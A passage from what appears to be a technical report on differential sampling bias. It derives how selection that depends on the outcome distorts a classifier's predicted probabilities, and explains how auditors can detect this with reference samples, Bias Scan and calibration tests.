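For a known or assumed Δ, the error in a consistent classifier's prediction depends only on the true rate. With Δ = 2, for example, the classifier overstates a 1% risk by one percentage point and a 40% risk by 17.

### The odds formula

Take the people in subgroup G who have features x. A fraction p of them have Y = 1. Selection keeps a fraction π(1) of these people and a fraction π(0) of the others, so by Bayes' rule the share of positives in the training data is

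p̃ = π(1)p / (π(1)p + π(0)(1 − p)).

Dividing top and bottom by π(0) leaves only the ratio π(1)/π(0), which is Δ:

**p̃ = Δp / (Δp + 1 − p).**

With p = 0.2 and Δ = 2 this gives 0.4/1.2, or 1/3, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people.

Sampling multiplies the odds by Δ, so it adds the same amount, log Δ, to the log odds of everyone in G. If Δ = 2, that amount is 0.69. Their probabilities change by different amounts, and most of the results below follow from this.

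*When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi) derives the same formula for undersampling, a distortion that data scientists create on purpose. When positive outcomes are rare, as fraud is among card payments, they often delete negatives at random until the two outcomes are equally common. If they keep every positive and a fraction β of the negatives, then Δ = 1/β. Experiments on undersampling are a good check on the theory because the experimenter knows Δ exactly.

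Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent result in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for populations with different overall rates. He assumed that positives have the same mix of features in both populations, and that negatives do too. Δ is then the overall odds in the training data divided by the overall odds in the target population.

That makes some very large values of Δ easy to calculate. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a data set of 303,814 pairs of countries in particular years, of which only 1,042 were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which can save up to 99% of the variable costs. If a researcher collects equal numbers of each, Δ is about 291, and a consistent classifier will return 0.5 for a pair whose true probability of war is 0.0034. To correct this error, King and Zeng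 subtract log Δ from the intercept of their logistic regression.

### When the predictions converge to the formula

The algebra so far describes the rates in the data. Ravishankar and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, a classifier's predictions converge to p̃ as the training data grow.

One assumption behind the formula is that the classifier is consistent. Misspecified models and small samples cause departures from the formula, and methods regarded as flexible can too. For example, *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) found that after undersampling, inverting the formula does not give correct probabilities for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

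The calculation also assumes that the training data cover the target population, meaning that every combination of features found in the population can also appear in the data. If a combination never appears, as when a lender refuses every applicant from a neighborhood, the prediction for it could be wrong in either direction, whatever Δ is for other combinations.

They also assume that every true rate p lies strictly between 0 and 1, although the formula still works at either extreme. If p is 0 or 1, everyone with those features has the same outcome, so selection can't change the mix, and the formula correctly returns p. The assumption matters more for their later proofs that an audit can detect the bias, because a subgroup where every true rate was 0 or 1 would have no bias to detect.

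The theorem assumes unlimited data, but the formula can work well with a few thousand records. Ravishankar and colleagues resampled the women's records in COMPAS, using values of Δ up to 10, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting data. An audit score that rises with the amount of overstatement almost exactly matched its theoretical value.

### Why more records from the same source don't help

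In the example with p = 0.2 and Δ = 2, the prediction bias is 1/3 − 1/5, or about 0.133. With 100 records at these features, the learned rate also has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.047. The total root-mean-square error, which combines the two, is about 0.141. With a million records, the random error nearly disappears and the total falls to about 0.133.

A random sample of nine people from the target population would estimate the rate equally well, since the standard deviation of its estimate is √(0.2 × 0.8/9), which is also 0.133.

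The large sample looks much more trustworthy, though. With 10,000 records, a 95% confidence interval would be about 0.324 to 0.343, far from 0.2. Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023) warn about this in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data*, which discusses research on electronic health records, where samples are so large that standard errors are close to zero and bias makes up most of the error.

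More records help if they come from a less distorted source, but one has to know something about the sources to tell which those are. In *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, Laforgue and Clémençon (2019) develop a method for combining several biased samples, which requires the user to know how each sample was selected. They argue that no learning method can have statistical guarantees without some understanding of the biasing mechanism.

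### The size of the error

Subtracting p from p̃ gives the prediction bias:

**p̃ − p = (Δ − 1)p(1 − p) / (1 + (Δ − 1)p).**

The factor p(1 − p) makes the error small when the outcome is nearly certain either way. Here are the values for Δ = 2.

| True rate | Prediction | Prediction bias | Prediction / true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 1.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.082 | 1.82 |
| 0.30 | 0.462 | 0.162 | 1.54 |
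| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.047 | 1.05 |

The last two columns can lead to different judgments about who is harmed most. An insurer that set premiums in proportion to predicted risk would charge people in the first row almost double, although their prediction is off by only one percentage point. For rare outcomes, the prediction is roughly Δ times the true rate. In the last row, the prediction is only 5% too high, but the predicted chance of *avoiding* the outcome is 0.053 when it should be 0.10. That error is large if the chance of avoiding the outcome is what matters, as it might be to a patient considering a risky operation.

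To find the peak, note that the bias grows with p for as long as p̃ rises faster than p does. The slope of p̃ is Δ/(1 + (Δ − 1)p)², which equals 1 when

p = 1/(1 + √Δ).

At that point the prediction is √Δ/(1 + √Δ), or 1 − p, so the true rate and the prediction are equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides. The gap between them is

(√Δ − 1)/(√Δ + 1).

| Δ | True rate where the bias peaks | Prediction there | Largest possible bias |
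|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The last column is useful because it depends only on Δ. Someone who is confident that Δ is no more than 1.25 can conclude, without knowing any true rates, that selection adds at most six percentage points to anyone's prediction. A classifier trained on the evenly split medical data set described earlier, where Δ is 99, would predict a 91% risk for a patient whose true risk is 9%.

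A Δ below 1 produces the same errors in reverse. With Δ = 0.5, the classifier understates the probability by up to 0.17, with the largest error at a true rate of 0.59.

### Informative features reduce the average error

The average bias in a subgroup depends on both the mean and the spread of its members' true rates. Suppose that Δ = 2 and half of a subgroup has Y = 1. If the features don't help predict which members these are, everyone has a true rate of 0.5 and the average bias is 0.167. If the features divide the subgroup into two halves with true rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the biases are 0.082 and 0.047, and the average is 0.065. If the features determine the outcome, every true rate is 0 or 1 and the bias is zero.

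This holds generally, because the graph of the bias against p is a single arch that curves downward throughout. When a new feature splits people with the same p into groups with higher and lower rates, the average bias at the new rates can't exceed the bias at the old one. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues illustrate the effect with two artificial problems, each with one feature and 10% positive cases. The bias was larger when the feature's values for positives and negatives overlapped a lot than when they were far apart.

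The argument assumes that adding the new feature does not change Δ, which is true if selection within the subgroup depends only on the outcome. If the new feature is something the decision-maker used, such as the loan officer's impression from an interview, adding it can also bring Δ closer to 1.

Comparing the overall positive rate in the training data with that in the population therefore doesn't give the average error. In the example, the training rate is 0.667 whether or not the features are informative, which is 0.167 above the population rate of 0.5. With the informative features, the average prediction for the target population is 0.565, so the average error is 0.065, less than half the difference between the rates.

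However, a lower average bias can hide a larger bias for some people. If Δ = 99 and 1% of a population has a disease, a classifier without features predicts 0.5 for everyone, which is 0.49 too high. Adding a feature that shows that all the cases occur in one tenth of the population lowers the average bias to 0.08, because the other nine tenths now get a correct prediction of zero. But the tenth with all the cases has a true rate of 0.1 and gets a prediction of 0.92, which is 0.82 too high.

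### How cut-offs move

Many users of a classifier act only if the prediction reaches some cut-off t. Since the odds of the prediction are Δ times the true odds, a cut-off of t on the prediction acts as a cut-off on the true rate of

**t / (t + Δ(1 − t)).**

If Δ = 2, a cut-off of 0.5 acts as a cut-off of 1/3, and one of 0.9 as a cut-off of 0.82.

This change can also be expressed as a change in the penalties for mistakes. If correct decisions carry no penalty, Elkan's rule sets the best cut-off at the penalty for a false alarm divided by the sum of the penalties for a false alarm and a miss. The best cut-off is therefore 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1/3 when a miss is twice as bad. In general, the distortion affects decisions in the same way as multiplying the penalty for a miss by Δ. Elkan proposed a formula for producing this effect deliberately. For example, someone who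 wants a cut-off of 1/3, but whose software always uses 0.5, can halve the number of negatives in the training data. Differential sampling bias produces the same effect unintentionally.

A large Δ can make the change drastic. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* describes a model trained on 679 lung nodules, 357 malignant and 322 benign. With a cut-off of 0.5, it misclassified about a quarter of each kind. The paper also discusses a screening program where only one nodule in a hundred is malignant. If selection depended only on malignancy, Δ is about 110, and the cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to an actual cancer risk of about 0.9%. Among 10,000 nodules, the model would flag about 75 of the 100 malignant ones and 2,475 of the benign ones, so only 3% of the flagged nodules would be malignant. This isn't necessarily a bad cut-off, since a doctor might well want to follow up a 1% risk of cancer.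 But it results from how someone put together a data set, and a user who reads 0.5 as an even chance won't know that the cut-off is so low.

The number of decisions that change depends on how many people have true rates between the two cut-offs. As an example, we use three subgroups of 1,000 people and a cut-off of 0.5 on the prediction.

| True rates in the subgroup | Δ | Average bias | Decisions that change |
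|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people at 0.1, 500 at 0.9 | 2 | 0.065 | 0 |
| 300 people at 0.4, 700 at 0.1 | 2 | 0.109 | 300 |
| 400 people at 0.49, 600 at 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.015 | 400 |

The third subgroup has the smallest average bias but the most changed decisions, so average bias is not a reliable measure of harm.

The changed decisions in the second subgroup are worse, though. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, acting on the 300 people with a true rate of 0.4 prevents 120 misses and causes 180 false alarms, a net increase of 60 errors. Acting on the 400 people at 0.49 prevents 196 misses and causes 204 false alarms, a net increase of 8. A wrong decision about people near the correct cut-off does the user little harm on average, because acting and not acting lead to almost the same number of errors. It may still matter a great deal to the people themselves, if the decision is whether to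 detain them.

### What happens to calibration and rankings

The distorted classifier is not calibrated, a problem researchers have often seen in models trained on deliberately rebalanced data. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-examines published clinical risk models, cites simulations in which rebalancing made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that undersampling damages the calibration of tree ensembles, and that the damage grows steeply as the outcome becomes rarer. The formula predicts this, since balancing a rarer outcome requires a larger Δ, but the paper attributes the miscalibration at its most extreme ratio, 70 to 1, mainly to how few records were left.

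If Δ is constant, the distortion does not change the order of the predictions within G, because p̃ always rises with p. A hospital that has room for 50 patients from G and takes those with the highest predictions would choose the same people with or without the distortion.

The bias is easy to miss because a popular measure of a classifier's quality, the AUC, depends only on the order of the predictions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative. If the same Δ applies to everyone, a consistent classifier has the same AUC as it would without the distortion, even if every probability is badly wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* points out that people routinely judge rebalancing methods by the AUC and by measures of how well the classifier finds positives, none of which shows whether the probabilities are right.

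With limited data, the distortion can even improve the ranking. Near p = 0, the prediction changes about Δ times as fast as the true rate, so undersampling spreads low rates apart and makes them easier to distinguish. It squeezes high rates together. The switch happens at p = 1/(1 + √Δ), where the bias peaks. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reasoned that undersampling should improve the ranking wherever the spreading outweighs the extra noise from having fewer records. They tested this on artificial data with 5% positives, generating 1,000 training sets of 1,000 records each. They measured the ranking by its Kendall correlation with the true order, which is 1 if the two agree completely. Balancing the data (a Δ of about 19) raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.75 among the 89% of test cases where they expected an improvement, but only from 0.75 to 0.78 among the others.

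When Δ differs between G and everyone else, the predictions can rank people from the two groups in the wrong order. Suppose Δ is 2 in G and 1 outside it. An outsider with a true rate of 0.5 gets a correct prediction of 0.5, but anyone in G with a true rate above 1/3 gets a higher one. If a program has 100 places, and its applicants are 100 people from G with a true rate of 0.4 and 100 outsiders with a true rate of 0.5, the predictions are 0.57 and 0.5. All the places go to G, and the program reaches 40 people with Y = 1 when it could have reached 50. A single cut-off for everyone has the same flaw, because it corresponds to a different true rate in each group.

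### When Δ varies with the features

If Δ varies within the subgroup, the formulas for a single x still hold with the value of Δ at that x, but the predictions are no longer guaranteed to rank the subgroup's members correctly. Suppose that some members of G have a true rate of 0.3 and a Δ of 4, while others have a true rate of 0.5 and a Δ of 1.5. Their predictions are 0.63 and 0.60, so the people with the lower true rate get the higher prediction. Two people are ranked in the wrong order whenever the one with the lower true odds has the larger Δ and the ratio between their values of Δ is larger than the ratio between their true odds. Here the ratios are 2.67 and 2.33. People with similar true rates are therefore the easiest to rank incorrectly.

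A varying Δ can also make a feature look like a cause of the outcome when it isn't. Kundu and colleagues show that if Δ depends on a feature, a logistic regression usually gets the weight on that feature wrong, not just the intercept. They mention case-control studies in which education affects who volunteers as a healthy control. Suppose a study includes every patient with some disease, 2% of healthy people with a degree and 1% of healthy people without one. Δ is then 50 for people with degrees and 100 for the rest. If the true risk is 1% with or without a degree, the model predicts 0.34 for people with degrees and 0.50 for the rest, so lacking a degree seems to double the odds of disease.

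*The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) gives the general rule for such comparisons. The ratio between two groups' odds in the selected data equals the true ratio multiplied by a term for how group and outcome interact in selection. In this report's notation, that term is one group's Δ divided by the other's. It equals 1 if selection depends only on the outcome, as in a standard case-control study, or only on the group.

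Some methods for rebalancing data also make Δ vary. SMOTE, for instance, adds artificial positives that resemble the real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found that the formula that corrects predictions after undersampling does not correct them after SMOTE, because SMOTE changes the mix of features among the positives as well as their number.

Using a single Δ when it varies will usually make the calculated average error somewhat wrong. Suppose everyone has a true rate of 0.5, but Δ is 1 for half of them and 4 for the other half. The biases are 0 and 0.3, which average 0.15, whereas giving everyone the mean Δ of 2.5 would produce a bias of 0.21. Using the mean overstates the average error here because each increase in Δ adds less to the prediction than the one before.

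Ravishankar and colleagues may have seen this effect in their data on New York police stops. They estimated a single Δ of 2.675 for a large subgroup, and their audit score was about 16% lower than the theory predicted, which they attribute to variation in Δ. The gap is in the same direction as in the example, but the comparison is loose because their score is not an average error and they estimated Δ from the subgroup's overall odds.

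## Testing a classifier's predictions for the bias

An auditor who knows neither Δ nor the true rates can still look for the bias by comparing predictions with actual outcomes. If Δ is above 1 in some subgroup, a consistent classifier will predict more positives there than occur. But this comparison can reveal the bias only if the outcomes come from a reference sample, which auditors often don't have.

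### Why held-back training data won't do

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. This part has the same distortion as the training data, so the test compares the classifier's predictions with p̃ rather than with the true probability. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, selection left 600 records, a third of them positive. If a developer sets aside 120 of these at random, about 40 will be positive, and a classifier that predicts 1/3 will look well calibrated even though the true rate is 1/5.

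*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes simulations of the equivalent problem with biased labels. As the bias grew, the predictor stayed calibrated against the biased labels but became less calibrated against the true ones.

A model can do well on selected test data and still rank people outside that data worse than guessing would. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm this condition with catheterization, an invasive procedure they order for few patients. Three models trained on patients who had the procedure predicted fairly well which of these patients would get a stent or bypass, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. For untested patients, the researchers compared the predictions with major cardiovascular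 events in the next 30 days, and the AUCs were 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Their explanation is that doctors rarely catheterize someone with a normal ECG unless something else is alarming. Among catheterized patients, those with normal ECGs therefore have a high rate of disease that ECGs don't show, and a model learns to treat normal ECGs as dangerous. In other words, Δ is largest for the people who look healthiest.

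A cardiovascular event is not the same outcome as a stent, so one might suspect that the change of outcome caused the drop. But the researchers also trained separate models for different forms of the disease and tested them all against the same 30-day events. Models for three types of heart attack kept AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients, while a model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. This pattern fits their explanation better. (The untested patients aren't a reference sample either, since selection shaped that group too. Outcomes like death are useful because hospitals can record them for both groups.)

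Statistical methods can estimate a model's performance on people whose outcomes are missing. *Beyond the Training Distribution* describes one that can give more weight to labeled records that resemble the unlabeled ones. But it assumes that selection is independent of the outcome given the recorded features, which is equivalent to assuming Δ = 1, so an auditor can't use it to test whether Δ differs from 1.

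### Fairness checks need representative data even when Δ is 1

Many audits compare groups by error rate instead of calibration. Kallus and Zhou (2018) showed in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that a classifier adjusted to have equal error rates across groups in the selected data can still have unequal ones in the target population. They call the remaining gap residual unfairness. It can arise even if selection depends only on recorded features, because error rates depend on how common each combination of features is.

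Suppose half of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups have a score of 0.9 and half have 0.6. A bank's records include all the creditworthy applicants from group A, but the bank was stricter with group B, so 80% of the creditworthy group B applicants in its records scored 0.9. A rule that approves everyone with a score of 0.9 would approve half of the creditworthy applicants in each group, but in the bank's records it appears to approve 50% in group A and 80% in group B. To equalize these rates, the bank could approve only five-eighths of the high scorers in group B, chosen at random. Both rates in the records would then be 50%, but the true rate in group B would fall to 31%, harming the group that the bank already treated more harshly.

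Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions on how selection changes each group's scores, the disadvantage falls on the same group as before. They also trained a model on New York police stops to predict who was innocent of carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that the police would target 11% of innocent people of each race in the data. They estimated that in the city's population, the rates would be 11% for white people, 14% to 15% for Black people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

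Kallus and Zhou estimated these city figures by reweighting the stops by precinct and race. They assumed that people of the same race and precinct were otherwise alike whether or not the police had stopped them. This is hard to believe, because the other features include the officers' reasons for suspicion. The estimated gaps depend on this assumption, though the theorem doesn't.

### How Bias Scan works

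Even with a reference sample, the auditor may not know which subgroup to check. Four features with five values each define nearly a million possible subgroups, and a fifth such feature raises the number to 29 million. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2017) introduced Bias Scan to search them. Ravishankar and colleagues used Bias Scan as the auditor in their theorems on differential sampling bias.

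Bias Scan compares two hypotheses about the test outcomes. Under the null hypothesis, every prediction is correct, so the odds of Y = 1 for each record are p̃/(1 − p̃). Under the alternative, the odds inside some subgroup S are q times the predicted odds, and the predictions outside S are correct. An auditor looking for overstated risks considers values of q below 1.

The score of a subgroup is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed outcomes are under the two hypotheses, with q set to the value that fits best. Using natural logarithms,

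**F(S) = max over q of Σ [y log q − log(1 − p̃ + q p̃)],**

where the sum runs over the test records in S and y is each record's outcome.

For example, suppose a subgroup has 300 test records with a prediction of 0.46, and 90 of them are positive. These are the expected results if p = 0.3 and Δ = 2. The best-fitting q is 0.5, because halving the predicted odds gives the observed rate of 0.3. The score is 16.3, so the outcomes are about 12 million times more probable if the true odds are half the predicted odds than if the prediction is correct.

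The search covers subgroups that one can describe by listing allowed values for each feature, such as "women, of any race, with no prior offenses". It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a random set of allowed values for every feature.
2. Pick one feature, hold the others fixed, and find the set of its values that gives the highest score.
3. Do the same for the other features, in random order, until no change to any one feature raises the score.
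4. Start again from another random choice, many times, and keep the best subgroup found.

The second step is fast because, for a fixed q, each value of the feature adds a separate amount to the score, so the best set consists of the values that add a positive amount. For a feature with six values, the algorithm needs to try only six sets rather than all 63. Each search can get stuck at a subgroup that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so the restarts are necessary. The version of Bias Scan in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, runs ten iterations by default.

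Some subgroup will always have a positive score by luck, so the auditor needs to know how high the best score would be if every prediction were correct. Zhang and Neill simulate this by repeatedly drawing new outcomes for all the records, using the predictions as probabilities, and running the whole search on them. If the best score on the real data is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, it is significant at the 5% level. Because every simulation includes the full search, the test accounts for the number of subgroups considered.

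In Zhang and Neill's experiments with artificial data, Bias Scan found bias spread over several related combinations of features about 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for a standard alternative, lasso regression on the prediction errors. The lasso did better when the bias was concentrated in one combination of two or three features. Bias Scan tends to exaggerate the bias it finds because it picks the subgroup where chance and real error add up to the most. When Zhang and Neill checked subgroups from several real data sets on held-out records, the errors were in the same direction but smaller.

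### How the score depends on Δ

Ravishankar and colleagues worked out what score to expect when a classifier has learned from distorted data. In their first theorem, the test records are fixed and undistorted, and the training data grow without limit. The score of the affected subgroup then converges to

**F(S) = F₀(S) + Σ [log(Δp + 1 − p) − y log Δ],**

where F₀(S) is the score that chance differences between the outcomes and the true rates would produce without any distortion. (If by luck there are so many positives that the predictions don't look too high, the score is 0.)

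As the test data grow as well, the contribution of chance becomes negligible, and the average score per record in the subgroup approaches the average of

**log(Δp + 1 − p) − p log Δ.**

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p̃ from p, a standard measure of how badly a probability p̃ accounts for events that really occur at rate p. Its definition is

p log(p/p̃) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p̃)).

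Because p̃ = Δp/(Δp + 1 − p), the first ratio is (Δp + 1 − p)/Δ and the second is Δp + 1 − p. Substituting them gives

p log(Δp + 1 − p) − p log Δ + (1 − p) log(Δp + 1 − p),

and the two terms with log(Δp + 1 − p) combine to give the formula above.

The divergence is zero when Δ = 1 and rises as Δ moves away from 1. For small distortions, it is approximately p(1 − p)(log Δ)²/2, so detecting a distortion half as large on the log scale takes about four times as many records.

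### The threshold for detection

The next theorem gives a threshold that an auditor can calculate without simulations. Let M be the number of feature profiles, meaning distinct combinations of feature values, in the test data. If the predictions are correct, the probability that the best score exceeds

**h(α) = 0.202M + 0.523 Φ⁻¹(1 − α)√M**

is at most α. Here Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The result requires many test records for each profile, and M has to be large enough for a normal approximation (more than about 30).

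The threshold increases with M because even correct predictions will be too high for some profiles by chance. A search that could choose any collection of profiles would pick exactly those. Ravishankar and colleagues show that each profile would then add at most 0.202 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of at most 0.523.

The number of test records doesn't appear in the formula. If Δ is above 1, the score of the affected subgroup grows in proportion to the number of records while the threshold stays the same. The third theorem therefore states that the probability of detection approaches 1 as records are added, however small the distortion is. The theorem relies on the same three assumptions that make the predictions converge to p̃, and the search must also be able to describe the affected subgroup.

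With 50 profiles and α = 0.05, the threshold is 10.1 + 6.1, or about 16.2. Dividing the threshold by the divergence gives the number of subgroup records at which the expected score reaches it.

| True rate | Records needed, Δ = 1.25 | Records needed, Δ = 2 | Records needed, Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61,000 | 5,400 | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | 6,800 | 620 | 130 |
| 0.30 | 3,000 | 300 | 72 |
| 0.50 | 2,600 | 270 | 73 |

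These numbers include only test records from the affected subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of the population, a random reference sample has to be ten times as large.

They also give only about a 50% chance of detecting the bias, because the number of positives varies around its expected value. At a true rate of 0.3, detecting the bias in 95% of samples takes about 500 records for Δ = 2 and 5,000 for Δ = 1.25.

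Adding features to the audit makes the bias harder to detect. If another feature doubles the number of profiles to 100, the threshold rises to 28.8, and the number of records needed rises from the 300 in the table to about 530.

The fourth theorem gives a value of Δ above which detection is certain for a given set of test outcomes, once the training data are large enough. This value is the Δ at which the score from the first theorem equals h(α). If the subgroup's test records all have a true rate of 0.3 and exactly 30% of them are positive, the value is about 3.2 for 100 records, 2.0 for 300, 1.5 for 1,000 and 1.13 for 10,000. The theorem doesn't rule out detecting a smaller Δ.

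### Why the threshold is conservative

The main reason is that the proof bounds the best score over every possible collection of profiles, while Bias Scan searches far fewer. The proof covers, for example, a collection of only white women under 25 and Black men over 60. Bias Scan can't select that collection, because allowing both sexes, both races and both age groups would bring in the other combinations too, so it has fewer chances to find a high score by chance alone.

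The constants are also worst cases. The mean contribution of a profile reaches its maximum of 0.202 under one condition and the standard deviation reaches its maximum of 0.523 under another, so they can't both be at their maximum. This matters less, because using the standard deviation that goes with the largest mean would lower the threshold in the example by less than 1. Profiles with different true rates or numbers of records may also be unable to reach the worst case together.

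Zhang and Neill audited risk predictions for 6,172 defendants, based on their COMPAS risk groups and prior offenses. Using Bias Scan, they found that the predictions were too high for women charged with misdemeanors in five of the ten risk groups. The average prediction was 0.38, but only 21% of these 202 women were recorded as reoffending. The subgroup's score was about 16, and simulation gave a p-value of 0.035. The ten risk groups, two sexes, two levels of charge and at least two age bands make at least 80 possible profiles. For 80 profiles, the formula's threshold h(0.05) would be about 24, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed this subgroup. Simulation is therefore better for an actual audit, while the formula is useful for planning how much data to collect.

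### Checking a subgroup chosen in advance

If the auditor already suspects a particular subgroup, no search is necessary. The auditor can compare the subgroup's average prediction with its observed rate and test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. With p = 0.3 and Δ = 2, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 95 records to detect the bias in 95% of samples, while Bias Scan with the threshold above needs about 500. With Δ = 1.25, the test needs about 1,000 records instead of 5,000. An auditor who checks ten such subgroups, and lowers the significance level to 0.5% to allow for this, needs about 160 records in each for Δ = 2.

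If knowledge of the selection process points to a few likely subgroups, the auditor should test those first and then scan for others that nobody thought of. A list chosen in advance can easily omit the affected subgroup, particularly if it is a combination such as young women with no prior offenses, and averages over larger groups may dilute the error too much to detect.

A comparison of predicted and observed rates should keep the sign of the difference. Many audits report a summary such as the integrated calibration index, which is the average *absolute* gap between the two rates across the range of predictions. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) shows that such summaries come out too high on average, especially in small samples. Taking absolute values stops random errors above and below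 zero from cancelling, as they would in an ordinary average. If a prediction of 0.3 is exactly right, the expected absolute gap is still about 0.037 with 100 records and 0.0037 with 10,000.

Checking a model on too few patients can make its calibration look worse than it is. One test of this used data from a large trial of heart attack patients and checked the same model on samples of different sizes, 100 times at each size. The average calibration error index fell from 13.0 per thousand with 500 patients to 4.4 with 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 12.0 with 500 patients, so nearly all of the apparent error at that size was noise.

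If an auditor compares this index between a large group and a small one, the small group tends to look worse even if the model is equally good for both. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports another misleading subgroup comparison, in which a preliminary version found significant calibration gaps between subgroups in the scores of deepfake detectors. Correcting how the estimator handled tied scores made the gaps no longer significant and cut the measured error in every subgroup by a factor of two to four. The problem with tied scores was different from the one in the heart attack data, but it was also worst in small subgroups.

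Bootstrap confidence intervals don't solve the problem, because the index is positive in every resample, so the interval excludes zero even for a perfect model. Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose several corrections. The correction that usually removed the most bias shrinks the whole curve of estimated errors until the curve, with noise added back, would produce the observed index. It reduced the 13.0 to 6.7, but sometimes made the estimate slightly less accurate when the model really was badly calibrated.

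The signed difference mostly avoids this problem for differential sampling bias. If Δ is above 1 throughout the subgroup, a consistent classifier overstates every member's risk, so no real errors in the opposite direction cancel the overstatement. If Δ is above 1 for some members and below 1 for others, the signed average can miss the bias, and the auditor has to divide the subgroup further.

### Later tests

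Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, extended the method to compare a protected class with everyone else. Their Conditional Bias Scan first estimates the outcome expected for each member of the class, based on similar people outside it with the same prediction. It then searches for the subgroup whose actual outcomes differ most from these estimates, and uses permutation tests to assess significance. On partly artificial data, it identified biased subgroups more accurately than two other auditing methods.

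Both scans need a reference sample, but they can give different results for the same classifier. If Δ is 2 for both women and men, a given prediction corresponds to the same true rate in both groups, so comparing them shows no difference, while the original Bias Scan can detect that all the predictions are too high. If Δ is 1.25 for women and 0.8 for men, a prediction of 0.5 corresponds to true rates of 0.44 and 0.56. The difference between the groups is then twice the error in either one, which gives the conditional version an advantage.

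All of these methods can flag errors too small to matter. Because a real classifier learns from limited data, its predictions are never exactly right, so a test for perfect calibration will reject any classifier given enough test records. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) instead chooses a tolerance δ and tests whether any subgroup's predictions are wrong by more than that. Since the largest possible bias depends only on Δ, a tolerance of 0.025 would allow the effect of any Δ up to about 1.1.

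One procedure uses part of the test data to train models that predict the classifier's errors. It then sorts the remaining records from largest to smallest predicted error and adds up their actual errors in that order. If the models have detected a poorly calibrated subgroup, the sum rises steeply at first and then levels off or falls. The procedure compares the peak with peaks from simulated outcomes in which the errors are exactly at the tolerance. It can find subgroups that Bias Scan can't, because it doesn't need them to be definable by a list of feature values, but it uses up some of the test data for training.

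Feng and colleagues applied their test to a model that predicted death within a year for patients of a San Francisco hospital. With 4,000 to 8,000 test records, it found understated risks in up to 100% of repetitions, more than five times the share for the existing methods they tried, which did not include Bias Scan. The affected patients were under 60 and had predicted risks above 40%.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests whether a model performs below a set standard in any subgroup above a minimum size. The auditor can decide what to sample next based on the results so far, whereas earlier tests fix the sampling plan in advance. This could help when each reference outcome requires an expensive medical test or a long follow-up.

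### Separating distorted sampling from a poor fit

A significant result shows that predictions and outcomes disagree, but not why. Zhang and Neill designed Bias Scan to find subgroups that a model fits badly because the model is too simple, and the scan does not distinguish this cause from distorted sampling.

Held-back training data cannot reveal the bias, but running the same test on them can partly separate the causes. If the predictions for a subgroup are too high in both the held-back data and the reference sample, the model probably fits that subgroup badly. If they match the held-back outcomes but are too high in the reference sample, the outcome rates in the two data sets differ, which suggests selection, concept shift or a difference in how the two sources recorded outcomes. The held-back data need enough records from the subgroup, since a test on few records can easily miss a poor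 fit. Even with plenty of data, a model that is too simple may learn only part of a distortion, and its predictions will then disagree with both sets of outcomes.

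## Allowing for models that learn the distortion only in part

The odds formula assumes a consistent classifier, but many models never learn the sampled rate at every combination of features. For example, a model may lack the variable that identifies the subgroup, or be too simple to treat the subgroup differently from similar people. The distortion then has a weaker effect on predictions for the subgroup but may also affect predictions for people outside the subgroup.

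### A model without the group variable

Suppose a quarter of the training records belong to subgroup G and the records are otherwise identical. Everyone's true rate is 0.2, and Δ is 2 in G and 1 elsewhere. A model that includes group membership learns 1/3 for G and 0.2 for everyone else, so it overstates the risk by 0.133 in G and makes no error outside it. A model without group membership has to give everyone the same prediction, which is the rate across all the records:

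0.25 × 1/3 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.233.

This is 0.033 too high for everyone, including the people outside G, whose records were not distorted.

The average error across the population is 0.033 with either model, but leaving out the variable spreads that error over four times as many people. Whenever the true rates are equal, each person's error without the variable is G's share of the records multiplied by the error that a consistent classifier would make in G.

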